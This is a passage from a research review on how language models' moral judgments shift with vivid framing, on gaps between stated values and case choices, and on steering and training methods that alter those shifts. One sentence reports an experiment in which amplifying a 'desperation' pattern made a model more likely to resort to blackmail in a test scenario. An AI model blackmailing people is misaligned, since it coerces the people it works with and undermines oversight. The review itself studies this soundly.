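The experiments disagree partly because the added words describe different people's experiences. Sauter and Schirmer describe victims whom the rule-breaking action would save, Saim and Jiang describe the narrator who acts, and Posner and Saran describe a defendant. If an action would relieve suffering, that is a reason to take it. A narrator's passing mood usually isn't a reason for anything, and sympathy for a defendant shouldn't outweigh clear precedent in an appeal. A model with good judgment could therefore change its verdict in the first experiment and keep it in the other two.

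This might also explain the conflicting results on model size. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, the smallest models reacted most to the narrator's emotions. In Sauter and Schirmer's, vivid suffering moved open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters by 4.6 points and those with more than 100 billion by 9.2 points. Perhaps larger models are better at recognising which feelings matter. But the group above 100 billion contained only two models, both from DeepSeek, so the difference could equally come from how DeepSeek trains its models.

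Both experiments included three of the same models, and Sauter and Schirmer give exact shifts for two of them. Vivid suffering moved Qwen3-8B by 6.8 points and GPT-5.1 by 3.7. The narrator's emotions produced a gap of 2.36 rating points for Qwen3-8B and 0.36 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was less sensitive on both tests, but the difference between the models was proportionally much greater for the narrator's emotions. This fits the idea that stronger models respond more selectively, although two models are too few to establish it.

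Sauter and Schirmer found that newer versions from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek versions shifted more. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that a scenario's framing may move GPT-3.5, a much older model, further from utilitarian answers than it moves people. A result for one model family or period is therefore a poor guide to another. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest models in the experiments on vivid suffering and emotion, both date from late 2025.

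The answer format matters too, because a small change on a scale from 1 to 7 may not show up in a choice between two options. Researchers also treat refusals differently. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), which gave the same dilemmas to people, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, used a follow-up message to make the models choose when they refused. Sauter and Schirmer treated a complete lack of valid answers as an even split. If vivid descriptions cause more refusals, these two methods can produce different shifts for the same model.

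The studies also differ in how they controlled for noise, and this difference is the hardest to correct afterwards. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over option orders and three ways of asking the question, which guards against the kind of bias that Oh and Demberg found, but they did not test irrelevant additions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did test them, but when they changed the point of view, they also changed the question. Saim and Jiang compared opposite emotions but had no neutral version such as "Feeling thirsty, I am buying a purebred puppy".

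A better experiment would combine these controls by giving each model four versions of the same dilemma. The first would be the original, the second would add twelve irrelevant words, the third would add twelve vivid words about the people on one side, and the fourth would add twelve vivid words about the people on the other side. All four would state the same harms and use the same question.

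## Comparisons of stated values with choices in particular cases

The experiments described so far give a model two versions of one case. Other researchers ask a model about its values in general, then give it cases where those values apply and measure how well the answers match. In the clinic case, they might ask how important it is to protect people who depend on a public service, and later ask whether the council should close the clinic. A model might call protection extremely important and then recommend closure. Before we call that hypocrisy, we need to know how the researchers scored the two answers and what a high rating for protection commits the model to.

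### The charge of hypocrisy

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, defined hypocrisy as a conflict between the values a model endorses in the abstract and its judgments of particular acts. They used moral foundations theory, which traces moral disagreement to a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory's standard questionnaire asks how relevant considerations such as unfair treatment are to right and wrong. The theory also has a set of short vignettes describing particular acts, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in a final exam, and the reader rates how wrong each act is from 1 to 5.

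Nunes and colleagues gave the questionnaire and 68 vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in a single conversation, and repeated this 100 times in each order. They treated each conversation as one participant and checked whether the questionnaire scores predicted the vignette ratings. In an earlier study of people, the questionnaire explained 17 to 38 percent of the variation in ratings. For the models, it mostly explained less than 8 percent, and never much more than 10. They concluded that both models, unlike people, were hypocrites.

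This method can't distinguish a model whose verdicts contradict its stated values from one whose values never change. People differ in their values, so a researcher can check whether those who care more about fairness are also harder on cheats. A hundred conversations with GPT-4 are more like a hundred interviews with one person. Suppose a model always rates fairness near the top of the scale and always condemns the exam cheat. If the small differences between conversations are random, its questionnaire answers won't predict its vignette ratings, even though the two agree. Across GPT-4's 189 usable conversations, the five questionnaire scores would explain nearly 3 percent of the variation in ratings by chance alone. They actually explained about 1 to 6 percent.

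When GPT-4 gave a high rating to one questionnaire item about a foundation, it tended to rate the other items on that foundation highly too, so the differences between conversations were not entirely random. But the model wrote its ratings as a list in one reply, and it may have kept to the higher or lower part of the scale within each list. A more direct test would count how often a model rates a value as highly relevant and then rates a violation of it as hardly wrong.

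*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, cites the study for the more modest claim that good results on such tests don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. Nunes and colleagues had also suggested that models learn which answers go with each kind of text without grasping the concept that connects them. Later evidence makes this less likely. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of 14 models as they read vignettes about each moral foundation. These patterns of activity also helped identify Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundation, and strengthening a pattern shifted the models' moral answers in a predictable direction. A model can have such a concept and still apply it unevenly, so these findings don't settle the question of gaps between general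 and particular answers.

### Ten values in conflict

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the general answers of ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with their answers in particular cases. It uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, in which universalism is concern for all people and for nature, and benevolence is concern for the people one deals with regularly.

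The general measure was a questionnaire of 40 short portraits, such as one of a person who wants everyone in the world to have equal opportunities. Each model rated from 1 to 6 how closely each portrait matched the model's own principles. For the particular measure, the researchers wrote 36 scenarios in which two values clash. In one, a country wants to secure regional dominance with a project that will devastate ecosystems downstream, which sets power against universalism. GPT-4o turned each scenario into five detailed versions, and the models said what the people involved should do. GPT-4o then rated from 1 to 6 how much the adviser resembled someone with each of the two values as a guiding principle. The comparison with the questionnaire uses only the 180 neutral conflict questions. The full set of 1,440 also includes versions that add pressure, assign a role or invite criticism of a value.

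Some models give higher scores than others across the board, so Zhang and colleagues measured each value against the average of all ten:

shift(v) = [C(v) − C̄] − [Q(v) − Q̄]

Here Q(v) is the questionnaire score for value v, C(v) is its score in the conflicts, and Q̄ and C̄ are the averages over the ten values. Suppose a model scores universalism at 5.8 on the questionnaire, where its average is 4.2, and at 4.9 in the conflicts, where its average is 3.8. Universalism falls from 1.6 points above average to 1.1, a shift of −0.5. These are the largest and most consistent of the actual shifts:

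| Value | Mean shift | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a move from broad ideals to practical priorities. The scenarios set universalism and benevolence only against power and achievement, never against each other, so the results don't show that models profess concern for all humanity and then favour people close by. Universalism also remained one of the models' strongest values in the conflicts, ranking second of ten for GPT-5.2 and first for Qwen3-Max, ahead of benevolence in both.

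The fall in universalism is also less certain than the rise in benevolence. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least eight of ten would move in the same direction about 11 percent of the time, and all ten only 0.2 percent of the time. Both figures are too low, because several of the models come from the same company and probably resemble each other.

A larger problem is that the conflicts are more concrete than the questionnaire and also require trade-offs. The questionnaire's portraits present one value at a time, so a model can endorse equality, loyalty and good manners without giving anything up. In a conflict it has to choose, so its support for a value can fall simply because that value now has a competitor. The clinic example shows how to separate the effects of the two differences.

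| | One value | Two values in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| General | "How important is it to protect patients who depend on a public service?" | "How important is it to protect such patients when the money could do more good elsewhere?" |
| Particular | "How important is it to protect the twelve patients who depend on this clinic?" | "How important is it to protect these twelve patients when the money could do more good elsewhere?" |

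Zhang and colleagues compare the equivalents of the top left and bottom right cells. To find the effect of concreteness, they would need to compare the two rows within a column, using the same answer scale for both.

The scales in their study differed because a model rated its own principles on the questionnaire, while GPT-4o rated the model's advice in the conflicts. Suppose a model tells the upstream country to build a smaller dam and compensate its neighbours. GPT-4o might give that advice a 4 for universalism because the advice also serves the country's interests, even if the model would give universalism a 6 on the questionnaire. The researchers did check GPT-4o's scores, which correlated at 0.87 on average with the models' own questionnaire ratings and at about 0.75 with three students' ratings of similarity. But a high correlation only means that two raters put the answers in a similar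 order. GPT-4o could still score universalism half a point lower when it rates free-form advice, a difference as large as the shift in question.

The content of the values also changed between the portraits and the scenarios. One benevolence scenario describes an athlete who is about to break a world record when a rival collapses. Advice to stop and help counts towards benevolence, but many people would help a stranger for the same reason. The problem is clearer for tradition. Its portraits include a devout religious person, and a model comparing this person with its own operating principles can hardly claim a religion. The same model can reasonably respect a family's customs when it advises them. Tradition may therefore have risen in all ten models because advising other people differs from describing oneself.

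Shifts of this size also occur when both sets of answers concern concrete conflicts and GPT-4o scores both. When Zhang and colleagues added an emergency and demanded an immediate choice, scores for security rose by an average of 0.58 points and scores for hedonism fell by an average of 0.47. Both changes occurred in all ten models. A half-point shift therefore does not by itself show that a model has moved from abstract to concrete thinking.

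### Advice on 3,000 everyday problems

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used the same 40 portraits but had models choose between fixed options, so no judge was needed. They collected 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten actions for every request, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers divided these into questions with four options and had ten models pick one option per question. A value's score was the share of choices that went to its actions.

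The questionnaire scores correlated with these shares at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for the 47 Americans who completed the same tasks and passed the attention checks. Huang and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap in both groups. There is little reason to think that the gap is larger in models, because each profile has only ten values. If we treat these as a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79.

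A low correlation could also arise without any failure to act on one's values. Someone who cares deeply about the natural world will still choose the sensible repayment plan when asked about credit card debt, and the researchers would record this as a choice for security. The shares therefore depend on what people on Reddit ask about and which of the ten actions happens to be good advice. The models' profiles also fit this explanation, since every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or higher and their average profile matched that of the human participants just as closely. The ten models, each from a different company, may be this similar because they share the same values or because they recognise the same good advice. To test which, the researchers could ask people to rate how sensible each action is, without mentioning values, and then compare choices between actions rated equally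 sensible.

Individual people differed far more than models did, and some pairs had strongly negative correlations. Part of this is measurement error. The models answered thousands of questions, but each person answered only about 107, so a value that someone would choose 10 percent of the time could easily come out at 7 or 13 percent.

The questionnaire was less stable than the scenario choices: rewording the instructions changed the models' questionnaire scores by 9.3 percent on average, compared with 2.5 percent for the choices. A gap between a model's stated values and its choices may therefore be due more to the questionnaire than to the model's conduct.

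Huang and colleagues also named a value for four models and asked them to pick the action that best reflected it. The models chose correctly 88.7 percent of the time. They did worse when asked to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 6.6 points for achievement. The researchers describe this as resistance to role-play, but an ambitious person doesn't always take the most ambitious option. When a parent with a sick child asks for advice about a promotion, someone who strongly values achievement may well choose to turn it down, so a model that plays this person well will sometimes give an answer that is scored as wrong.

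### One moral theory, several arguments

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz and colleagues tried to hold the model's moral principles fixed. They wrote four scenarios and added arguments from one of three moral theories: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their outcomes; and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Each scenario had three arguments from each theory, always followed by the question "Is this morally correct?" Three small open models each answered every prompt once. Human annotators and a system based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers checked each pair of answers from the same model for contradictions.

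The highest reported rate of contradiction was 78 percent, or seven of nine pairs in a single setting. The results allow us to compare that setting with the others.

| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the shops | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Dividing library funds between busy and small branches | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
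| Funding care for dying children or screening that saves more adults | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee who has broken the rules | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Of 108 pairs, 19 conflicted, or about 18 percent. The share was 25 percent for deontology, 19 percent for utilitarianism and 8 percent for virtue ethics. Nokhiz and colleagues report higher averages for utilitarianism (22 percent) and virtue ethics (about 14 percent), which don't match the individual results.

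The arguments within a theory differ in substance as well as phrasing. One prompt about the mother describes lying to her as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. In each case, the model is asked whether the action is morally correct. The two questions concern opposite actions and appeal to different duties. Deontologists disagree about how to rank such duties, so a model can reason as a deontologist in both answers and still weigh the duties differently.

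The published example of a contradiction in this setting is also weak. Llama 3.1 8B wrote in one answer that whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences, and in the other that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother from harm. In both, it treated the lie as a possible act of compassion. The researchers count the answers as conflicting because the two lists of relevant factors are not logically equivalent, but a person who gave both answers would hardly seem confused.

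The example about the libraries has a similar problem. The model first called it "morally justifiable" to give resources to small branches, which became an obligation in the translation. The model later wrote that favouring busy branches could be justifiable from a utilitarian perspective. Two options can both be justifiable, so the contradiction appears only in the translation. The example about the employee is more convincing. In one answer, the model allowed that dismissal might be the only correct option if the company valued strict adherence to its policies. In the other, it called it crucial to explore alternatives before making a final decision.

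Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study has no baseline for how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The method might also find a contradiction between two answers to an identical prompt if they list slightly different considerations.

### From blame to the choice of a patient

Questionnaires omit the step between a general judgment and a decision. Hosseini and colleagues examined that step in the kidney cases, where models blame patients for harmful behaviour about as much as people do but usually allocate the organ at random. They asked whether the patient was responsible for the behaviour, for the resulting disease and for going without treatment.

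With extended reasoning, models also came close to people's ratings of responsibility for the disease and for missing out on treatment. But while 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient with no history of harmful behaviour, only 9.4 percent of answers from reasoning models and 24.7 percent from the other models did so.

The models' choices are consistent with their answers about fairness. On a seven-point scale, models agreed fairly strongly that deciding by past behaviour would be unfair (5.6), while people were close to neutral (3.9). The models held the patient responsible but denied that responsibility should decide who lives, so choosing on another basis was not a failure to act on their judgment. Hosseini and colleagues accept this, and describe the models as internally consistent but committed to a different principle from most people. People's answers may be harder to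 reconcile, since most people chose by past behaviour but were, on average, unsure whether it was fair. The averages can't settle this, because those who thought it unfair may have been the ones who chose at random.

A model might have called the practice unfair only to defend a choice it had already made in the same conversation. The researchers checked this by asking each question in a separate session, and got much the same results. They also read the written reasoning of models that rated a patient highly responsible and then chose at random. In most of these answers, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside in favour of fairness or equal treatment. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced a decision, but here it agrees with the separate ratings.

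The models still gave responsibility some weight. When the patient had known the risks, models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to the other patient 37.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.6 percent when the patient had no easy way of knowing them. We would expect this if responsibility mattered to the models but usually mattered less than equal treatment.

### When a mismatch is incoherent

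Most general values give a reason for acting without settling every case. Someone can sincerely believe in honesty and still lie to a dying mother because sparing her more grief matters more. A model can likewise rate the protection of patients very highly and still recommend closing the clinic because the money would save more people elsewhere. Its answers would contradict each other only if it had endorsed a principle that settles the case, such as "a council must never close a service when patients will die as a result". The disputes that researchers gave to judges in Brazil and Poland come closer to testing for such a contradiction, because each general question concerned the same rule as the particular dispute. When a principle and a verdict do conflict, reflective equilibrium allows revising either one.

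This defence can excuse any recommendation, because someone can always claim afterwards that another value outweighed the one the model had endorsed. To make that claim testable, a tester can ask the model beforehand, in a separate session, whether the principle should decide cases of that kind or only count as one consideration. The tester can then vary the considerations on each side. If closing the clinic would save no money and help nobody, a model that gives weight to the patients' welfare should recommend keeping it open. It should also do so if closure would cause enough deaths. If the model recommends closure in every version, the value it stated makes no difference to its advice.

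A model also needs reasonably stable priorities for one value to outweigh another consistently. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for such priorities in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They used vignettes covering seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. If a model judges harm worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than harm, no ranking can explain its choices. Each model judged six sets of vignettes in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices in total.

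In 36 of the 60, the model's preferred answers fitted a single ranking, far more than chance would produce. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, and choosing at random within each pair would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts (5,040 possible rankings out of 2,097,152 possible sets of answers). Wasson and colleagues nevertheless see the result as weak evidence of structure.

The rankings were much less stable when the order of the options changed. Swapping the two situations in every pair changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm first among the seven wrongs before the swap and second to last after it, and the order of most of the other wrongs also reversed. A strong preference for one position could produce this, much as a preference for one option did with Llama 2 7B in the self-driving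 car dilemmas.

When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, that ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set, so averaging hid differences between the sets. Part of the average ranking may also reflect severity, because people had rated the physical harm examples as worse than the disloyalty examples in every set.

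All five models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read their preferences from the probabilities of the first word, so models that reason before answering may have steadier priorities. But the result affects how we should interpret every gap in this kind of study, because if a model's apparent ranking of values exists only as an average, a choice that departs from it isn't an exception to a priority the model otherwise follows. For the clinic, a tester should first ask the model to compare the deaths, the loss of other services and the unfairness of singling out twelve patients, two at a time and in both orders. It makes sense to ask whether the advice to the council departs from the model's ranking only if those answers form a stable one.

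## Interventions on models: internal representations, steering and fine-tuning

A model's answers can show that its advice depends on how a case is described, but they don't show what inside the model caused the change. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine and alter its internal activity. Most of these experiments use open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current systems.

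A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and processes them through a series of layers. In each layer it represents a token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a simple formula that looks for one concept in those numbers:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the numbers in the activation, and researchers set the w's and b by training on labelled examples. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 3 and 1. If the weights for "compassion" are 1 and −2 and b is zero, the score is (1 × 3) + (−2 × 1) = 1.

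Activation steering changes the activation while the model is running, often by adding a multiple of the same weights. Adding the weights once changes the activation values from 3 and 1 to 4 and −1, which raises the score to 6. The researcher then checks whether the model's answer changes.

A probe might detect a stronger compassion pattern in a model's activations after the model reads the twelve life stories than after it reads the bare number, even if the pattern has no influence on the model's advice. But if steering the pattern changes the advice, the pattern can at least influence it.

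### Abstract values in concrete events

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, used both methods to test whether a model represents a value the same way when it reads a definition and when it reads a story. They studied ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 about something else. The training text consisted of short explanations of these sentences, and GPT-4o rated each word from 0 to 6 for how closely it related to the value. The probes learned to predict those ratings from the activations.

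The researchers then applied the probes to stories about particular events and to written reasoning about particular decisions. In one story, children find a diary and spend hours deciphering it, which shows curiosity without naming it. In all six models, the probe for each value gave higher scores to text about that value than to text about the others. This resembles what Yu and colleagues found for moral foundations and suggests that models don't represent general values and particular cases entirely separately.

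When Zhang and colleagues steered models by strengthening the pattern for a value, the models more often judged that a particular event involved that value and more often chose the option that fitted it. Weakening the pattern had the opposite effect. But steering didn't change the models' average answer about whether abstract passages related to the value. The researchers suggest that abstract values may be "stable anchors" inside the model.

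The difference may simply come from how they chose the test items. They removed events and decisions for which the model already strongly favored one answer, so the remaining answers were easy to change. They kept such items in the abstract test, where the model rated some passages as almost certainly relevant and others as almost certainly irrelevant. A fair comparison would need abstract passages for which the model's answers were as uncertain as they were for the remaining events and decisions.

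*BACH-V* also has no matched pairs. Its abstract passages explain a value and its stories describe events, so it can't show whether a model's verdict on one outcome would change if that outcome were described differently. The paper doesn't test whether a steered model still responds to facts that should matter. A model steered strongly enough towards equality might favour equal treatment whether closing the clinic would cause twelve deaths or 1,200.

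Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion concepts is closer to the idea that a sad story affects a model through something like emotion. It found internal patterns for emotions such as desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. The work didn't test descriptions of victims, however. To apply it to the clinic, a researcher would have to measure the emotion patterns after each briefing, suppress any difference between them, and check whether the advice still differed.

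### Turning the response to suffering up and down

Sauter and Schirmer come closest to that experiment. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with their own dilemmas, such as the one about the hostages, and extracted a separate direction for each kind of rewrite. For vivid suffering, they recorded the activation at the last token of the original dilemma and of its vivid version, then subtracted one from the other:

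uᵢ = h(vivid version of dilemma i) − h(original version of dilemma i)

What the versions share should largely cancel out. They then averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those where the vivid wording had more effect. If it raised the probability of breaking the rule from 20 to 50 percent, the dilemma got a weight of 0.3. If it lowered the probability, the weight was zero. To steer the model, they added the average direction, s, at every token:

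new h = h + αs

They also rescaled the result so that the activation kept its original length. A positive α should increase the response to suffering and a negative one should reduce it. They tried strengths from −5 to 5 on 32 dilemmas not used to find the direction.

The table gives the results of the straight lines they fitted, in percentage points of rule-breaking relative to the original dilemma without steering.

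| Strength (α) | Vivid version, steered | Original version, steered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −10.6 | −15.1 | 4.5 |
| 0 | +2.4 | −1.1 | 3.5 |
| +5 | +15.4 | +12.9 | 2.5 |

(At zero strength the original version can't really shift, so the −1.1 is an error in the fitted line.)

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that steering can reliably raise or lower sensitivity to context. The second column supports this if a developer steers only the vivid versions. But steering changes the model's verdicts on the original versions just as much, although these contain no vivid suffering. Applying the same steering to every request would make the model break rules less often in both versions and hardly change the gap between them. The direction therefore seems to control the model's tendency to break rules more than its sensitivity to the description. This is to be expected, because the weights favour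 dilemmas in which the vivid version led to more rule-breaking. The directions for stated consequences and relationships show the same pattern.

Strong steering also lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge and moral judgment. At −5 on the direction for suffering, the score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.8 to 65.8 percent, and the average over five tests of moral judgment fell from 65.5 to 62.8 percent. The drop was much larger on one of the five, a test of everyday moral judgments, where accuracy fell from 70.8 to 58.6 percent. On two of the others, the model scored almost exactly 50 percent at every strength, so those tests couldn't be used to detect damage. A strength of −1 would be enough to cancel most of the average shift in the vivid versions, and it lowered accuracy on everyday judgments by only 1.4 points.

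These pairs come closer to testing concrete against abstract descriptions than anything in *BACH-V*. But the vivid versions also add facts, such as the recording of the hostages, so a direction that reduces the model's response to the screams may also reduce its response to that evidence. Sauter and Schirmer recognise the general danger, which they call "contextual blindness", but they didn't test whether the steered model could still tell a routine case from an urgent one.

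### Removing framing from the activations

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce flips rather than control their direction. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They rewrote these in three ways: telling the story in language that favours a particular value, stressing short-term or long-term consequences, and describing an option more vividly. For vividness, they rewrote only the option the model had originally rejected. For example, "Censor the post" became "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

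Their method, VALIGN, leaves the model's weights unchanged and has three parts. A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and to rely on its core values. The software then adds a direction taken from the model's own account of the values it uses to make decisions. Finally, it removes four directions along which the activations changed most when the researchers made descriptions more vivid or shifted their time frame:

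new h = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − (h·v₂)v₂ − (h·v₃)v₃ − (h·v₄)v₄

Here h·v₁ measures how far the activation points in the direction v₁. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). This erases everything the first number represented, including any relevant fact encoded in the same direction.

The table compares the flip rates with those for a plain paraphrase, which is the noise floor.

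| Rewrite | Model | Paraphrase | Before VALIGN | After VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden story | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0% | 39.9% | 12.8% |
| | Mistral 7B | 21.4% | 36.3% | 31.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5% | 47.2% | 32.5% |
| Time frame | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3% | 30.2% | 13.3% |
| | Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8% | 37.9% | 19.5% |
| Vividness | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5% | 17.4% | 13.4% |
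| | Mistral 7B | 11.3% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.0% | 14.0% | 11.3% |

VALIGN reduced the flip rate in every row. But vivid wording hadn't caused more flips than a paraphrase, so there was little framing effect to remove. In the moral dilemmas alone, the flip rate for vivid wording exceeded the noise floor by only 0.2 to 3.3 points. Vivid wording did cause more large flips, in which the probability of an answer changed by at least 15 percentage points. For Llama, large flips made up about 9 percent of vivid cases, compared with 1 percent of paraphrases. VALIGN didn't reduce them, and afterwards they made up 10.7 percent of vivid cases.

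Hwang and colleagues found that a system prompt with only a general instruction to rely on values sometimes worked as well. Llama's flip rate for vividness fell to 10.8 percent, lower than with the full method, and Qwen's fell to 11.9 percent, but Mistral's rose to 9.7 percent. An instruction to judge objectively appeared to make Llama much worse, with a flip rate of 46.2 percent. The researchers note that such prompts also change the answers to the original questions, so this figure may not be due to vividness.

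The experiment includes no completely unseen kind of framing. The value-laden story comes closest, because the researchers found the four directions they remove using only changes of vividness and time frame. Llama flipped on 11.9 percent of value-laden stories without the removal step and 12.8 percent with it, so removing the directions didn't help with a different kind of framing. VALIGN did reduce flips when two familiar kinds of framing appeared together, from 28.1 to 15.7 percent for stories that were both value-laden and vivid.

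Unlike most work of this kind, *Framing Matters* also checks whether the steadier answers are right. On triage questions, accuracy rose for all three models, by up to 8.2 points. On conflicts between obligations, it rose for Qwen but fell for the other two, including by 18.8 points for Mistral on value-laden stories. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the added values may conflict with what the task requires. VALIGN may also have removed information about which obligation was more pressing. They could test this by changing the stakes while keeping the description's style fixed, then comparing the model's responses with and without VALIGN.

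The vivid rewrites are the closest of the three to a concrete description, but they don't quite match the originals in content. The vivid version of the censorship option adds that censoring the post will stop it from spreading, so a model that switches to that option may be responding to the added claim.

### Asking the question the other way round

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses only prompts, so it also works on models whose internal activity is inaccessible. The model answers a question, then rewrites the question with the opposite wording. Next, it writes a guideline for answering both versions consistently and fairly, and uses that guideline to check and revise its first answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

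DeFrame was tested on social bias. In one question, a man and a woman are the last to leave a party, and the model has to say who was acting calmly or, in the other version, irrationally. The text gives no clue, so the correct answer to both is "unknown". Framing disparity is the difference between the model's bias scores on the two kinds of question. Across eight models, DeFrame reduced this disparity by 92 percent on average and overall bias by 93 percent.

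The test can't tell us whether the model still uses evidence when it has some. Each bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of biased answers − 1)

so a model that always answers "unknown" gets zero on both kinds of question and has no disparity. DeFrame's own instructions recommend "unknown" or "cannot determine" when evidence is lacking. The original benchmark includes versions in which the text does identify the right person, but Lim and colleagues didn't use them. Much of the improvement may also come from asking the model to check its work. On questions about disability, a simple request to recheck the answer for bias reduced Llama 3.1 8B's disparity from 12.3 points to 2.1, and the full method reduced it to 0.2.

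A second test used practical decisions, such as whether an insurer should approve a claim or, in the other version, reject it. These cases contain real evidence for and against each person, so they are more like the clinic. The researchers measured, in log-odds, how much more favourably a model treated women than men, and how much this changed with the wording. The average size of that change fell from 0.168 to 0.075, but Qwen2.5 7B alone accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the average fell only from 0.080 to 0.070. The disparity grew in three of the eight models.

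Lim and colleagues tested only positive and negative wordings, not concrete and abstract descriptions. A model could apply their steps to the clinic's life stories by rewriting them as "twelve additional deaths". The reverse would be harder, because the model would have to invent details, such as a bus driver or a mother with asthma, and those details might influence its advice.

### Concrete writing in the training data

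Prompts and steering act on a model after training. A developer can also change what the model learns during training, where concrete writing may have an unexpected effect. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in each pair differed in one of ten features, such as emotional language, moral vocabulary or concrete detail. In one pair, about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, the concrete passage mentions the cold steel of the panel and the sound of claws scraping. The abstract one says only that a crew member opened the panel and perceived movement.

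They trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages with a given feature and another on the 100 without it, and repeated this five times. The base models were Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They then tested each trained copy on 50 questions about animal welfare, each with two ready-made answers, one more favourable to animals than the other. The score is the average log-probability per token of the more favourable answer minus that of the other. The table shows how much training with the feature raised or lowered the score compared with training without it.

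| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedged claims | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts one, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. The result for moral vocabulary fits this explanation, but the result for severe harm doesn't. The severe-harm passage describes an animal bleeding from deep cuts and states no position, yet training on it strengthened the preference in both models. Its counterpart differs in its facts, describing an animal resting comfortably. The effect may depend on whether the details concern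 the animal's suffering. The details about steel and scraping claws give little information about how the animal feels.

A model trained on confident text may prefer the favourable answer partly because of its style, which would help explain the results for certainty and hedging. The researchers acknowledge that the favourable answers tend to use more direct sentences and the others more concessions. The effects are also small compared with the models' initial preferences. Before training, Llama preferred the favourable answer by 0.774 on average and chose it on 48 of 50 questions, so a change of 0.064 would alter few choices.

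The experiment varies the training documents but keeps the test questions the same, so it doesn't show whether concrete training text makes a model more or less sensitive to how someone describes a case. A follow-up could give both trained copies the two clinic briefings and compare the shifts in their advice. It should also vary the number of deaths, because training that strengthens a moral position could make a model hold it regardless of the stakes.

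### Training a model to give the same answer

Consistency training aims directly at invariance by teaching a model to answer an altered prompt as it answers the original. In the simplest version, the model answers a plain prompt, x, and the developer trains it to give that same answer, y, to the altered prompt, x′. Training reduces the loss

L = −log P(y | x′)

where P(y | x′) is the probability that the model gives answer y after reading the altered prompt. If that probability rises from 25 to 50 percent, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer, because the model supplies its own target.

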